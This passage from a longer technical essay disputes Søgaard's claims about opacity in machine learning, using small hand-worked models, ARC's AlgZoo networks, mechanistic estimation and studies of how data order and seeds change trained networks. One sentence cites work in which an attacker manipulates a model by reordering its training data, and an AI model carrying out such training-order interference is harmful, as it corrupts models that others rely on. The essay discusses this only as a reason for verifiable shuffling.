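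Søgaard's counterexample is a small Naive Bayes classifier with an added rule that reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The combined model is nonlinear, and a child could understand the added rule. This refutes the claim that *only* linear models are intelligible. But the passage Søgaard quotes from Zerilli claims instead that linearity is enough to keep a model intelligible, which the counterexample doesn't refute.

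Søgaard also argues that if neural networks are always unintelligible, decision trees must be too, because engineers can translate networks into trees. This argument leaves out how much the translation can enlarge the model. A tree that treated each straight piece of the folding network as a separate case would need more than a million branches to replace 120 parameters.

Zerilli's distinction is useful to an overseer, but Søgaard's single category of inference opacity does not make it. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a weighted sum of 10,000 factors. Nobody can take in the whole sum, but a reviewer can look up how much an applicant's income contributed and work out how much higher it would have had to be for approval. Each extra pound of income adds the same amount to every applicant's score. If the bank uses a nonlinear network instead, the reviewer can run it again with a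 higher income, but the answer may hold only for that application.

### Nine million parameters that amount to one

Deep networks without activation functions, which Søgaard mentions in his reply about missing properties, cause trouble for his own conclusion. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write a standard network with L hidden layers as

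M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ_L( W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ₂( W⁽²⁾ φ₁( W⁽¹⁾x ) ) … )

Each W is a matrix holding one layer's weights, and each φ is an activation function. Without the activation functions, only a product of matrices remains, and the product of any number of matrices is a single matrix.

A network of this kind with one input, one output and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has 9,002,000 weights, but multiplying its weight matrices together gives a single number. If that number is 3, the output is three times the input. That explains why an input of 2 gives an output of 6, and an account of every intermediate sum would add nothing to the explanation.

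Søgaard could answer that people understand the multiplied-out network because it is a small model. This seems right, but it changes the claim. The relevant size is then that of the simplest model that does the same thing, and the number of parameters in the file is only an upper limit on it. A linear network with a million inputs still has a million numbers after the multiplication, so it can be just as opaque as the giant Naive Bayes classifier.

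A nonlinear network can be much larger than its explanation, and the explanation can be hard to find, as a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows. The firm built a network by hand, with about 2,500 linear layers, and published all its weights. The network output 0 for almost any text. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student called Alex spent days simplifying it. He cut about two million nodes to 75,000 by merging redundant neurons, but the result was still too complicated for the software he was using to solve it. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times, guessed that the network computed a hash function (which turns a text into a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse), and confirmed by trial that the function was MD5. The network can be explained in one sentence: it checks whether the MD5 code of the text matches a stored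 value.

The one-sentence explanation is nearly right, but Alex also found that the network computes the wrong code for texts longer than 32 characters, because of a mistake its makers didn't know about. An evaluator who accepted the explanation would have been wrong about all of those texts. People also designed this network around a known algorithm, so it is not evidence that training produces networks that can be explained so briefly.

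A model's opacity does not depend only on the length of its shortest description. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from June 2026, contains two examples that show this. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without a training set, has a very short description in principle, consisting of the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. Anyone with these could recreate the program, but they would be no closer to knowing why it makes a particular move. A long string of random digits has no description shorter than itself, but "it's random" covers everything important about it. Experts need a short description that lets them work out the answer to their question in reasonable time, and parameter count is a poor guide to whether one exists.

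### Networks that find the second-largest number

Søgaard's hypothesis about small models is easier to test, because a single small, opaque model would refute it. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI safe, published some candidates. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

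These networks take in one number at a time. At each step they compute new values for their hidden neurons from the old values h and the latest number x:

h ← ReLU(A·h + b·x)

Here A and b are tables of weights that stay the same at every step. After the last number, another table of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The team studied three of these networks closely and built a better version of each by hand.

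| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built version | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons | No |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The hand-built version of the 10-parameter network finds it by subtraction. Its two neurons, u and v, both start at zero. At each step, the new u is ReLU(−u + v + x) and the new v is ReLU(u − v − x). If the numbers are 3 and then 1, u and v are 3 and 0 after the first step, and 0 and 2 after the second. The score for the first position is u − v, or −2, and the score for the second is v − u, or 2, so the network picks the second position, where the 1 was.

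The trained network does almost the same thing with less tidy weights. To explain it, the researchers divided all possible pairs of numbers into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and both coefficients are positive. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. In the other two, the closer the coefficients are to equal, the more often the network answers correctly, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured by running the network.

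### Explaining a model by predicting its accuracy

That calculation is an example of what the Alignment Research Center means by an explanation. Explaining why a network performs well requires a *mechanistic estimate* of its accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. The usual way to estimate accuracy is by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 10,000 random lists would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. But sampling does not show why the network is accurate, and it relies on the assumption that untried inputs resemble those already tried.

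Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses an extreme case to illustrate the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation. Suppose a simple argument from a network's structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only those hundred inputs as 1 and must leave the others at 0 until someone supplies a structural reason to think they behave the same way.

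A mechanistic estimate can be inaccurate. For a network that chooses among ten positions, assuming that it is right 10% of the time by luck counts as one. The team therefore asks whether an estimate is, on average, at least as close to the truth as sampling with the same amount of computation. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations gave a result that sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to match.

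*Surprise accounting* is a harder test of whether an explanation is complete. It measures, in bits, how much the explanation leaves to chance. A fact that had an even chance of being otherwise counts as one bit. For the smallest network, the researchers checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of weights, which counted as 14 bits. Finding which coefficient was larger in each of four regions added 4 bits, and the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions added about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than the selection that training applied to reach such an accurate network, so the researchers are fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood.

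All this goes beyond what Søgaard's definition requires. Someone could explain a network's outputs by describing its method, for instance that it subtracts one number from the other, without knowing how often the method fails. A mechanistic estimate has to account for the failures too. This extra requirement is useful when evaluating a model for release, because the failures that matter most may be too rare to show up in any sample. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the events were independent could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

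In one respect, however, the Alignment Research Center asks for less than Søgaard, because it doesn't require people to understand the explanation. The explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided that an algorithm can use it. A network could therefore pass this test and still be inference-opaque. It could also fail even though experts understand its outputs quite well, so a failure alone doesn't refute Søgaard's hypothesis. The centre also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so there is some room for dispute about what counts as passing.

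### The network with 432 parameters

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so going through them one at a time is feasible only for tiny networks. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to shorten the work. They roughly matched sampling and think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure of this.

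In the 432-parameter network, they looked instead for neurons with a recognisable job and found some. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far, which is roughly the sum of their values. Roughly, at each step neuron 2 takes the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the list begins 2, 5, 3, the pair goes from (0, 2) to (2, 3) to (5, 0), and the sums are 2, 5 and 5. Three more neurons compute similar quantities, two of which involve the largest number so far with one position left out. These two help with the task because, when the position left out holds the largest number, the largest of the rest is the second-largest.

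This accounts for five of the sixteen neurons. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in their hand-built version. They also had no way to deal with the errors in their approximations, which grow as the neurons get more complex. They have set an open challenge to produce a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling on this network, which they would regard as a major research breakthrough.

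Several readers took up the challenge in the comments. One found that a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared accounted for about 99% of the variation in the values of four neurons. That reader only partly understood how the weights produced this pattern and had not looked at ten of the other neurons. Martin Keane found that the network became 100% accurate when he set every number except the largest two to zero, so its mistakes apparently come from numbers that ought to be irrelevant. He also found that disabling almost any neuron seriously harmed the network's performance, and that the network seemed to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

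Later comments in that discussion returned to multiplying matrices. Once it is known which neurons ReLU sets to zero at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear and can be combined into a single matrix. That matrix is different for every pair of positions that the largest and second-largest numbers can occupy, and a list of ten has 90 such pairs. This describes much of what the network does, but a mechanistic estimate would still require deducing from the weights which neurons are set to zero, instead of observing this in runs.

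The problem seems to have remained open through the autumn. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully. On 12 November the center's blog listed no follow-up to AlgZoo, though someone may have solved the challenge elsewhere. A related contest accepted entries until 17 October (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*), but it concerned networks with random weights.

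Random networks are a different problem, and in some ways an easier one, even when they are far bigger. Wu and colleagues studied random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have 327,680 weights. They estimated the average output by calculating how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input, and beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Their method's advantage over sampling grows as the layers get wider, even though this adds parameters, but shrinks with depth. In *Predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry reports that formulas alone could not beat the best sampling methods on the contest's earlier networks, which had 32 layers of 256 neurons. Estimating an average output doesn't explain any single output, so these results don't make random networks transparent. They do show that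 the difficulty of the 432-parameter network comes from what training put into its weights, not from their number.

Whether that network refutes Søgaard's hypothesis depends on what counts as small, and he gives no number. He does say that 50,000 parameters are too many for transparency, and that older spam filters and credit models had hundreds or thousands. If 432 is small, the network is a good candidate for a counterexample, because specialists still cannot say what most of its neurons do after substantial effort. But their progress suggests that more work might explain it, and Søgaard's definition sets no time limit. If 432 is not small, the hypothesis survives, but size explains less than he thought, because a linear spam filter with 432 weights is just as large and anyone can read off what each word added to its score.

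## How the order of the training data changes the model

Søgaard traces training opacity to incremental training, because the same batches of data in a different order may produce different weights. Developers normally shuffle the data at random and, by his account, keep no record of the order. Without that record, someone who has the data and the finished model may be unable to explain how one led to the other. How much this matters depends on whether the order changes only a few decimal places in the weights or also the answer that a patient or loan applicant receives.

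### Two examples in two orders

Anyone can train a perceptron with two weights by hand. Its score for an example is the weighted sum of the example's two numbers, and it answers "+" if the score is positive and "−" otherwise. Suppose both weights start at 0 and there are two training examples, A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 2), for which the right answer is "+". The algorithm takes one example at a time. If the example's score is not positive, the algorithm adds the example to the weights, and otherwise it leaves the weights alone. (The full rule also subtracts examples of the other class that the perceptron gets wrong, but there are none here.)

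If A comes first, its score is 0, so the weights become (2, 1). B then scores 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, which is positive, so the weights stay at (2, 1). Further passes through the data change nothing. If B comes first, the weights become (1, 2), A then scores 4, and training ends with the weights at (1, 2).

Both perceptrons classify all their training data correctly, but they classify the new point (1, −1) differently. The first gives it a score of 2 − 1 = 1 and labels it "+", while the second gives it a score of 1 − 2 = −1 and labels it "−". Nobody could predict the label from A and B alone.

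A rule that adds every example to the weights, whatever its score, ends at (3, 3) in either order. This rule also takes the examples one at a time, so learning step by step is not enough to make the order matter. The perceptron's final weights depend on the order because its current weights determine whether it uses an example.

### When the order makes no difference

Søgaard claims that incremental training is sufficient for training opacity unless something guarantees that the order of the examples does not affect the result. His example of an exception is ID5R, an algorithm that revises a decision tree as each new example arrives. It keeps counts at every question in the tree and rearranges the questions when a different one becomes more useful, so it produces the same tree whatever the order. Two related algorithms, ID4 and ID5, lack this guarantee, and Søgaard says they lead to training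 opacity.

Gradient descent can have a similar guarantee if the model is simple enough. The one-weight model that predicts w·x ended at 1.24 or 1.32 after one pass, depending on which of its two examples came first. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, sets out the standard explanation for such gaps. A step on batch A moves the weights, so the algorithm then computes B's gradient at a different place:

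∇L_B(after A) ≈ ∇L_B − ε·H_B·∇L_A

Here ε is the learning rate, and H_B (the Hessian) is a table that gives the rate at which each entry of B's gradient changes with each weight. Working out the same expression for the opposite order and subtracting gives the difference between the two results:

(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ ε²·(H_B·∇L_A − H_A·∇L_B)

In the one-weight model, the two starting gradients are −8 and −1, and their rates of change are 8 and 2. The difference is therefore 0.01·(2·(−8) − 8·(−1)) = −0.08, which is exactly 1.24 − 1.32.

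Smaller steps make the gap much smaller because of the factor ε². If training repeats the two examples many times and slowly reduces ε towards zero, both orders approach w = 1.4, where the total loss is lowest. The order changes the values w takes along the way, but both orders approach the same value because the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. With ε fixed at 0.1, they would instead settle at about 1.38 and 1.48.

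The loss of a neural network usually has many low points. Some are duplicates, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change the network's function. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Other low points belong to different functions that fit the training data about equally well, like the two perceptrons. A small difference early in training can decide which low point the weights move toward, and later steps may only bring them closer to it. Two orders of the same data may therefore lead to different low points, but this doesn't tell us how often they do, or whether anyone using the models would notice.

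### Small changes at the start of training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how easily training runs diverge. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a chosen point, they copied the network, altered the copy slightly and trained both to the end. Both networks received the same batches in the same order, with all other sources of randomness fixed, so any difference between the finished networks came from the alteration. The researchers then measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, or *barrier*, means the two networks lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape.

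Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, equal to 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier. Relabelling the neurons to match the two networks as closely as possible did not lower the barriers. This suggests that the networks were probably not copies of each other with the neurons rearranged, although Kwok and colleagues concede that a better matching method might show that they were.

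Both copies received the data in the same order, so the experiment did not measure the effect of order. But one kind of alteration imitated an extra training step on a random batch, and if a disturbance that small can separate two runs, a different first batch probably can too. Kwok and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which two copies of a partly trained network received their batches in different random orders. The copies ended up in separate valleys only if they were made very early in training. Much of the effect of order on the kind of solution a network reaches may therefore come from a small part of the run.

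Larger batches, a slower build-up of the learning rate and wider, shallower networks all made training more stable, but combining the last two did not remove the barriers at the start. Image classifiers that had already learned one task were much more stable when they learned another. But when Kwok and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT on five new tasks, the version with the longest previous training was the least stable on two of them.

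### Separating order from other kinds of chance

Most experiments on randomness in training compare runs with different random seeds. A seed usually fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so a difference between two such runs can't be attributed to order alone, and sometimes order plays no part in it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model for text and images had different seeds, but the code did not pass the seed to the data shuffler, so all three runs read the same batches in the same order.

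Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained an image generator repeatedly, varying one source of randomness at a time. They measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower values are better. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a language model with 300 million parameters, with five runs per condition. The table gives the standard deviation between runs.

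| What varied between runs | Image generator, FID | Language model, loss |
|---|---|---|
| All the intended sources together | 0.438 | 0.0082 |
| Random noise that the training method adds at each step | 0.336 | – |
| Starting weights only | 0.294 | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 0.0072 |
| Only rounding differences in the hardware | 0.047 | – |

For the image generator, the order mattered less than the starting weights or the added noise. The standard deviation in FID was 0.221, well under 1% of the average of about 34.7. Most reshuffled runs had nearly identical scores, but a few were noticeably worse, so a developer who tried only two or three orders might easily conclude that order makes no difference.

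The last row shows the effect of rounding alone. Computers that divide the work among several chips round their sums slightly differently each time, which typically moved the final weights apart by 5–6% of their overall size but hardly changed the scores. Two networks can therefore differ in most of their weights and still score about equally well.

In the language model, varying either the order or the starting weights alone produced nearly as much spread as varying both. Five runs are too few to say which matters more. If the two effects were independent and added up, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105 instead of the observed 0.0082. The image generator's sources of chance overlap similarly. Attributing a certain percentage of the variation to the order would therefore be misleading.

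Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, give a stronger reason for caution. They trained small language models on facts about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw a code for each city but not its coordinates. They then trained each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each joined two cities. The four cities in each of these training questions were either all in the Americas or all outside them. Yang and Park tested whether the model could also answer questions that mixed the two groups.

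Across 278 seeds, the losses at the end of the first stage were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. To find out why, Yang and Park took ten seeds and paired the starting weights of each with the data order of every other, which gave 90 new combinations. A seed's original accuracy barely correlated with how well its starting weights did with other orders (−0.12) or how well its order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best of the ten seeds had originally reached about 41%, but its starting weights averaged 15% with the other orders, and its order averaged 18% with the other starting weights. One new combination reached 36%, although the two seeds it came from had scored 30% and 25%.

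There was only one run for each combination, so some of this may be noise. Still, neither the order nor the starting weights seem to have been good in themselves, as one would expect if the effect of a batch depends on the weights at that moment. An investigator who recovered a run's order but not its starting weights might know very little about why the run turned out as it did.

The order in the second stage mattered less. Yang and Park took seven models from the first stage and trained each one on the new task with 14 different data orders. Differences between the seven models accounted for about 90% of the variation in the results, compared with 74% in a larger repetition with 43 models.

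Some properties of training hardly depend on the random starting weights or the order of the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimated which kinds of text contribute most to a language model's learning at each stage. The broad pattern was similar whether only the starting weights or only the order changed, though it was perhaps a little more sensitive to the order.

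### Stable averages and unstable answers

Most of these figures are averages over many test questions or images, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Two models that each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right can disagree on as many as 40 of them.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured both. They extended Pythia, a family of language models that anyone can download and study, so that there were ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run used the same text collection but had its own starting weights and its own order. Because the program shuffled whole documents before cutting them into stretches of equal length, the stretches themselves also differed between runs.

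Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between runs of the same size. The exceptions were two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, in which the loss had suddenly jumped during training. Runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, as measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. κ rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%.

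Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size to see where such disagreements arise, comparing the probabilities the models gave to every possible next word. At first the runs became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Then they moved apart as they began to use the context, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed most on common words such as "the", and they disagreed more on rare words at the end of training than before it began.

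There is less evidence about larger language models, because few groups can afford to train one several times. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with eight random seeds. Their accuracy varied greatly on many benchmarks, and substantial variation remained when all runs used the same data order. So other tests or training recipes may not produce averages as consistent as those of the Pythia models.

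*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on artificial data before ordinary text improves a language model. It repeated a run with 3 billion parameters under three seeds, changing both the starting weights and the order of the training data. For every category of practical task, the effect went in the same direction under all three seeds, but on a test of grammar it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A change of seed can therefore reverse a small effect without reversing a large one. Three seeds are too few to show how often an unusually bad run occurs, and because the starting weights and the order changed together, their effects can't be separated.

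Larger models are not necessarily more consistent. Fehlauer and colleagues found that consistency improved with size, but Dufour and colleagues found that the relative spread of their image generator's scores stayed at about 1–2% for all four sizes they tested.

A hospital that wants to know roughly how accurate a new model will be can often expect another training run to give a similar figure. A patient has less reason for confidence in their own diagnosis, because a model from another run on the same scans might have given the opposite answer. In that case, "the model learned this from the data" is at best an incomplete explanation of the diagnosis.

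### Orders chosen on purpose

All these experiments used random orders. LeDoux, an independent researcher, chose the order deliberately and obtained a far larger effect. The task was addition modulo 9,973, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 9,973. A small network trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and had to learn to add the others. LeDoux ordered the same training pairs in four different ways.

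| Order of the training pairs | Result on pairs the network had not seen |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, the same on every pass | 99.5% correct after 487 passes |
| One random order, the same on every pass | 99.5% correct after 659 passes |
| A new random order on each pass | 0.30% correct after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the right answer | 0.01% correct after 5,000 passes, no better than chance |

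LeDoux's explanation starts with the part of the gradient that depends on the order of the data, which comes from the Hessian term. LeDoux measured this part at about 85% of the size of the gradient accumulated over a pass, for all four orders. When the data is reshuffled, this part changes direction from step to step, so most of it cancels out in the long run. If the order is the same on every pass, the contributions can build up instead.

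There is direct evidence that the first order, based on 99, affected how the network represented numbers. Networks that learn this kind of addition tend to represent numbers with waves, somewhat as a clock face represents hours by angles. In the network trained on this order, the main wave repeated 101 times over the range of numbers, which is about 9,973 divided by 99. No single training example contains this frequency, yet it appeared under all six seeds that LeDoux tried, even though each seed also selected a different set of pairs.

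The setting was extreme, however. With a smaller modulus and 26.5% of the pairs, the network also learned the task from reshuffled data, and a fixed order made it learn only about 20% faster in a single-seed comparison. LeDoux ran the reshuffled and answer-sorted versions of the main experiment with one seed each. One of the six runs with the order based on 99 stalled at 20–25% accuracy. Fixed orders may also be unusually helpful in this task because almost any of them contains some periodic pattern, which the network needs for its waves. In a language model that reads most of its data only once, the effect of the order cannot build up over hundreds of passes.

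Even so, an auditor cannot rely on the contents of the training data alone. They could check all 300,000 pairs, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the network would learn to add. LeDoux also cites 2021 work by Shumailov and colleagues, in which an attacker could damage or manipulate a model by reordering the examples without changing them. A random shuffle that the developer can verify would make this interference harder.

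A finished model can also contain clues to the order. Language models are more likely to repeat text from late in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this tendency to test whether a text or a model derives from a training run whose order is known. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers trained a model on two sets of made-up names, one after the other, and then trained it to identify which set a name came from. On names left out of this second step, it was right about 79.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Such clues could help an investigator check a developer's log or place some of the data roughly in time, but they provide far less information than a full list of batches.

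### The same task done in different ways

Models from different runs can also reach the same answers through different internal computations. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters on a simple language task. In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", the correct next word is "Anna". All ten runs chose the right name 91–99% of the time.

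The researchers wanted to know which attention heads carried the answer. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another, and these models have 144 of them. The researchers replaced the output of chosen heads with what the same heads had produced for a similar sentence with a different answer, then checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. In two runs, replacing one head was enough to switch the answer more than 90% of the time. Four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the researchers found had five heads.

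Some of these differences may be smaller than they look, because a set of heads fails the test if it succeeds 89% of the time but passes at 91%. But the cut-off can't account for all of them, because the best single head switched the answer for 99.4% of sentences in one run and only 23.6% in another. The arrangement can also change within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of sentences for which one head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

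In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained each model design up to 50 times and looked for matching attention heads across the runs. Heads in the first and last layers usually had close counterparts in other runs, while heads in the middle layers had them less often. The *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, was more consistent across runs than the heads. Models trained with weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, were also more consistent overall.

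Models can differ internally without using different methods. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine runs of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. A tool that had learned to pick out features in one model's residual stream did worse than a constant guess on another's. After McCann rotated the second model's residual stream to line up with the first's, the tool worked almost as well as it had on the first. The two models apparently held much the same information in different coordinates.

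This is compatible with what He and colleagues found, since two models can hold the same information at a given layer but use different heads to put it there. It does mean that comparing raw weights or activity will exaggerate how different two models are. McCann worked alone and with small models, so it is unclear whether a rotation is enough for larger ones.

Comparing networks by their activity can give the opposite result from comparing them by their weights. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 small networks on four tasks that involved memory and producing patterns. As the tasks became harder, the networks' activity over time became more alike from run to run, but their weights became less alike. Larger networks were more consistent in both activity and weights.

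Most of these comparisons changed the seed, not the order alone, so they show that training data and a training recipe do not fix a model's internal workings, but not how much of the variation is due to order. This variation limits what an overseer can carry over from one model to the next. If researchers find the one head that carries an answer and the developer then retrains the model, the researchers will have to search again, even if the new model scores the same. These comparisons do not settle whether two such models also follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs.

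### Whether order sensitivity makes a model opaque

The perceptron's weights depend on the order of its training data, but they are easy to explain to anyone who knows that order. The weights are (2, 1) because A came first. This dependence makes the perceptron opaque only when the order is unknown. In a large network, a missing record is only part of the difficulty. An expert who had the complete order, the starting weights and all the settings could in principle replay the run, but might still have no shorter explanation of why a particular weight came out as it did.

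A model can also be hard to explain even when the order of its training data doesn't matter. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. With a small penalty on large weights, it has exactly one best set of weights, which training can reach whatever the order of the data. But with a million inputs, each weight depends on all the others and on all the data, and nobody could find it by counting, as they could with Naive Bayes. Order independence therefore removes only one obstacle to explaining the weights. This example doesn't refute Søgaard, who claims only that incremental training is sufficient for training opacity, but it suggests that ID5R is easy to explain mainly because its tree follows from simple counts.

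His claim also covers more models than an overseer needs to worry about. He defines training opacity in terms of the parameters, which the order of the data nearly always affects. An overseer is more likely to ask why a model is accurate, has a certain habit or gave a certain answer. The order helps to explain any of these only if a different order would have changed it. All ten of the Pythia runs with 160 million parameters learned to continue the sentence about the keys with "Anna", so the data and the training recipe largely explain that ability, but they do not explain why one of those models relies on a single head and another on five.

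Retraining a model several times, with the data reshuffled each time, can help explain its behavior even when nobody kept a log of the original run. If a bank's model treats a group of applicants badly in every run, investigators should look at the data and the training method. If this happens in only one run out of ten, they also have to consider the chance events of that run. Retraining requires the training data, the original settings and enough computing power for the repeated runs, so it is practical for a spam filter but very expensive for a large language model.

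## What a complete record of training would explain

Retraining a model several times is a way to manage without a log of the original run. A developer could also keep the log, recording every batch in order, the starting weights, the settings and the code. On Søgaard's account, this would make the network's history accessible. Stein and Raidl think that a run may be hard to understand even with full access, because training is a complex dynamical system in the same sense as the weather or a population of predators and prey. If they are right, requiring developers to keep complete logs would help auditors less than Søgaard's account suggests.

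### What it takes to repeat a run exactly

According to Stein and Raidl, the learning algorithm, settings, training data and source code completely describe a training run. Repeating the run exactly requires more detail about these than the list suggests.

A complete record of training has to include the exact examples the network received, batch by batch, after all filtering and shuffling. A random seed can replace the order of the examples and the starting weights, but only with the same version of the program that turns seeds into random choices. The record also has to include the settings and every change people made to them during training. For the household robot, it would have to include every return to a saved checkpoint, and either the weights of the earlier model that the run started from or a complete record of that model's training.

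The last requirement for an exact repeat is identical arithmetic. Computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips that share the work of training may add their results in whatever order the results arrive, which is why Dufour and colleagues' image generators ended with different weights even when only the rounding varied. An exact repeat therefore needs software that fixes the order of addition in every sum, and usually the same type of chip.

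A developer could avoid the problem by saving all the weights after every update. For the small language model in *One Model, Two Paths*, this would take about 8.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on one large hard drive.

### What a replay leaves unexplained

If a replay ends with the same weights as the released model, the auditor knows that this data, in this order, leads to these weights. This is a useful check on the developer, because a log with a missing batch would be very unlikely to produce a match. But like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, the auditor may have checked every computation without understanding why it came out as it did.

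A log was enough to explain the perceptron trained on two examples, but nobody can read a large network's log in the same way. The auditor could repeat the run without a particular batch to see what changes, but each such test requires another run, and the new weights may differ partly because removing the batch altered all the later updates.

Søgaard calls reducing training opacity an uphill battle and compares it to asking how someone came to be the person they are. He estimates that a summary of the training history would have to cover at least m × n² interactions for a network with n parameters trained on m batches. He describes this as the number of parameter updates, but that number is m × n. The square makes sense only if he is counting influences between weights, since the update to each weight can depend on the current value of every other. For the small language model, there are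 4.4 trillion updates and about 5.9 × 10²⁰ influences.

Both figures measure the length of the log, which may be much longer than the explanation. For example, when the one-weight model that predicts w·x is trained repeatedly on the single example x = 2 with correct answer 3, its weight goes from 0.5 to 1.3, then 1.46, then 1.492. After k steps it is exactly 1.5 − 0.2ᵏ. That formula covers a million updates, and it also shows that the weight approaches 1.5, with the gap shrinking fivefold at each step. No one has such a formula for a realistic network, but Søgaard's count doesn't rule out a short account of its training.

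Søgaard's own proposal is to skip the steps and predict the final weights from a small number d of characteristics of the dataset. This leaves d × n relationships to learn, and he assumes d has two digits. But shuffling a dataset changes the resulting weights without changing characteristics such as the dataset's size and class balance, so such characteristics can't determine the weights. He also suggests predicting only properties of the finished model, such as its performance. This is more promising, although he warns that it may lose a lot of information. *TuneAhead* (2026) does something close to this for language models. It uses statistics of the dataset and signals from a short trial run to predict how well fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset) will work. The paper warns against using the prediction as a safety filter, because the method doesn't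 assess whether the training would make a model harmful.

### Three properties of complex systems

Stein and Raidl identify three properties that make complex systems in nature hard to understand, and find all three in the training of neural networks.

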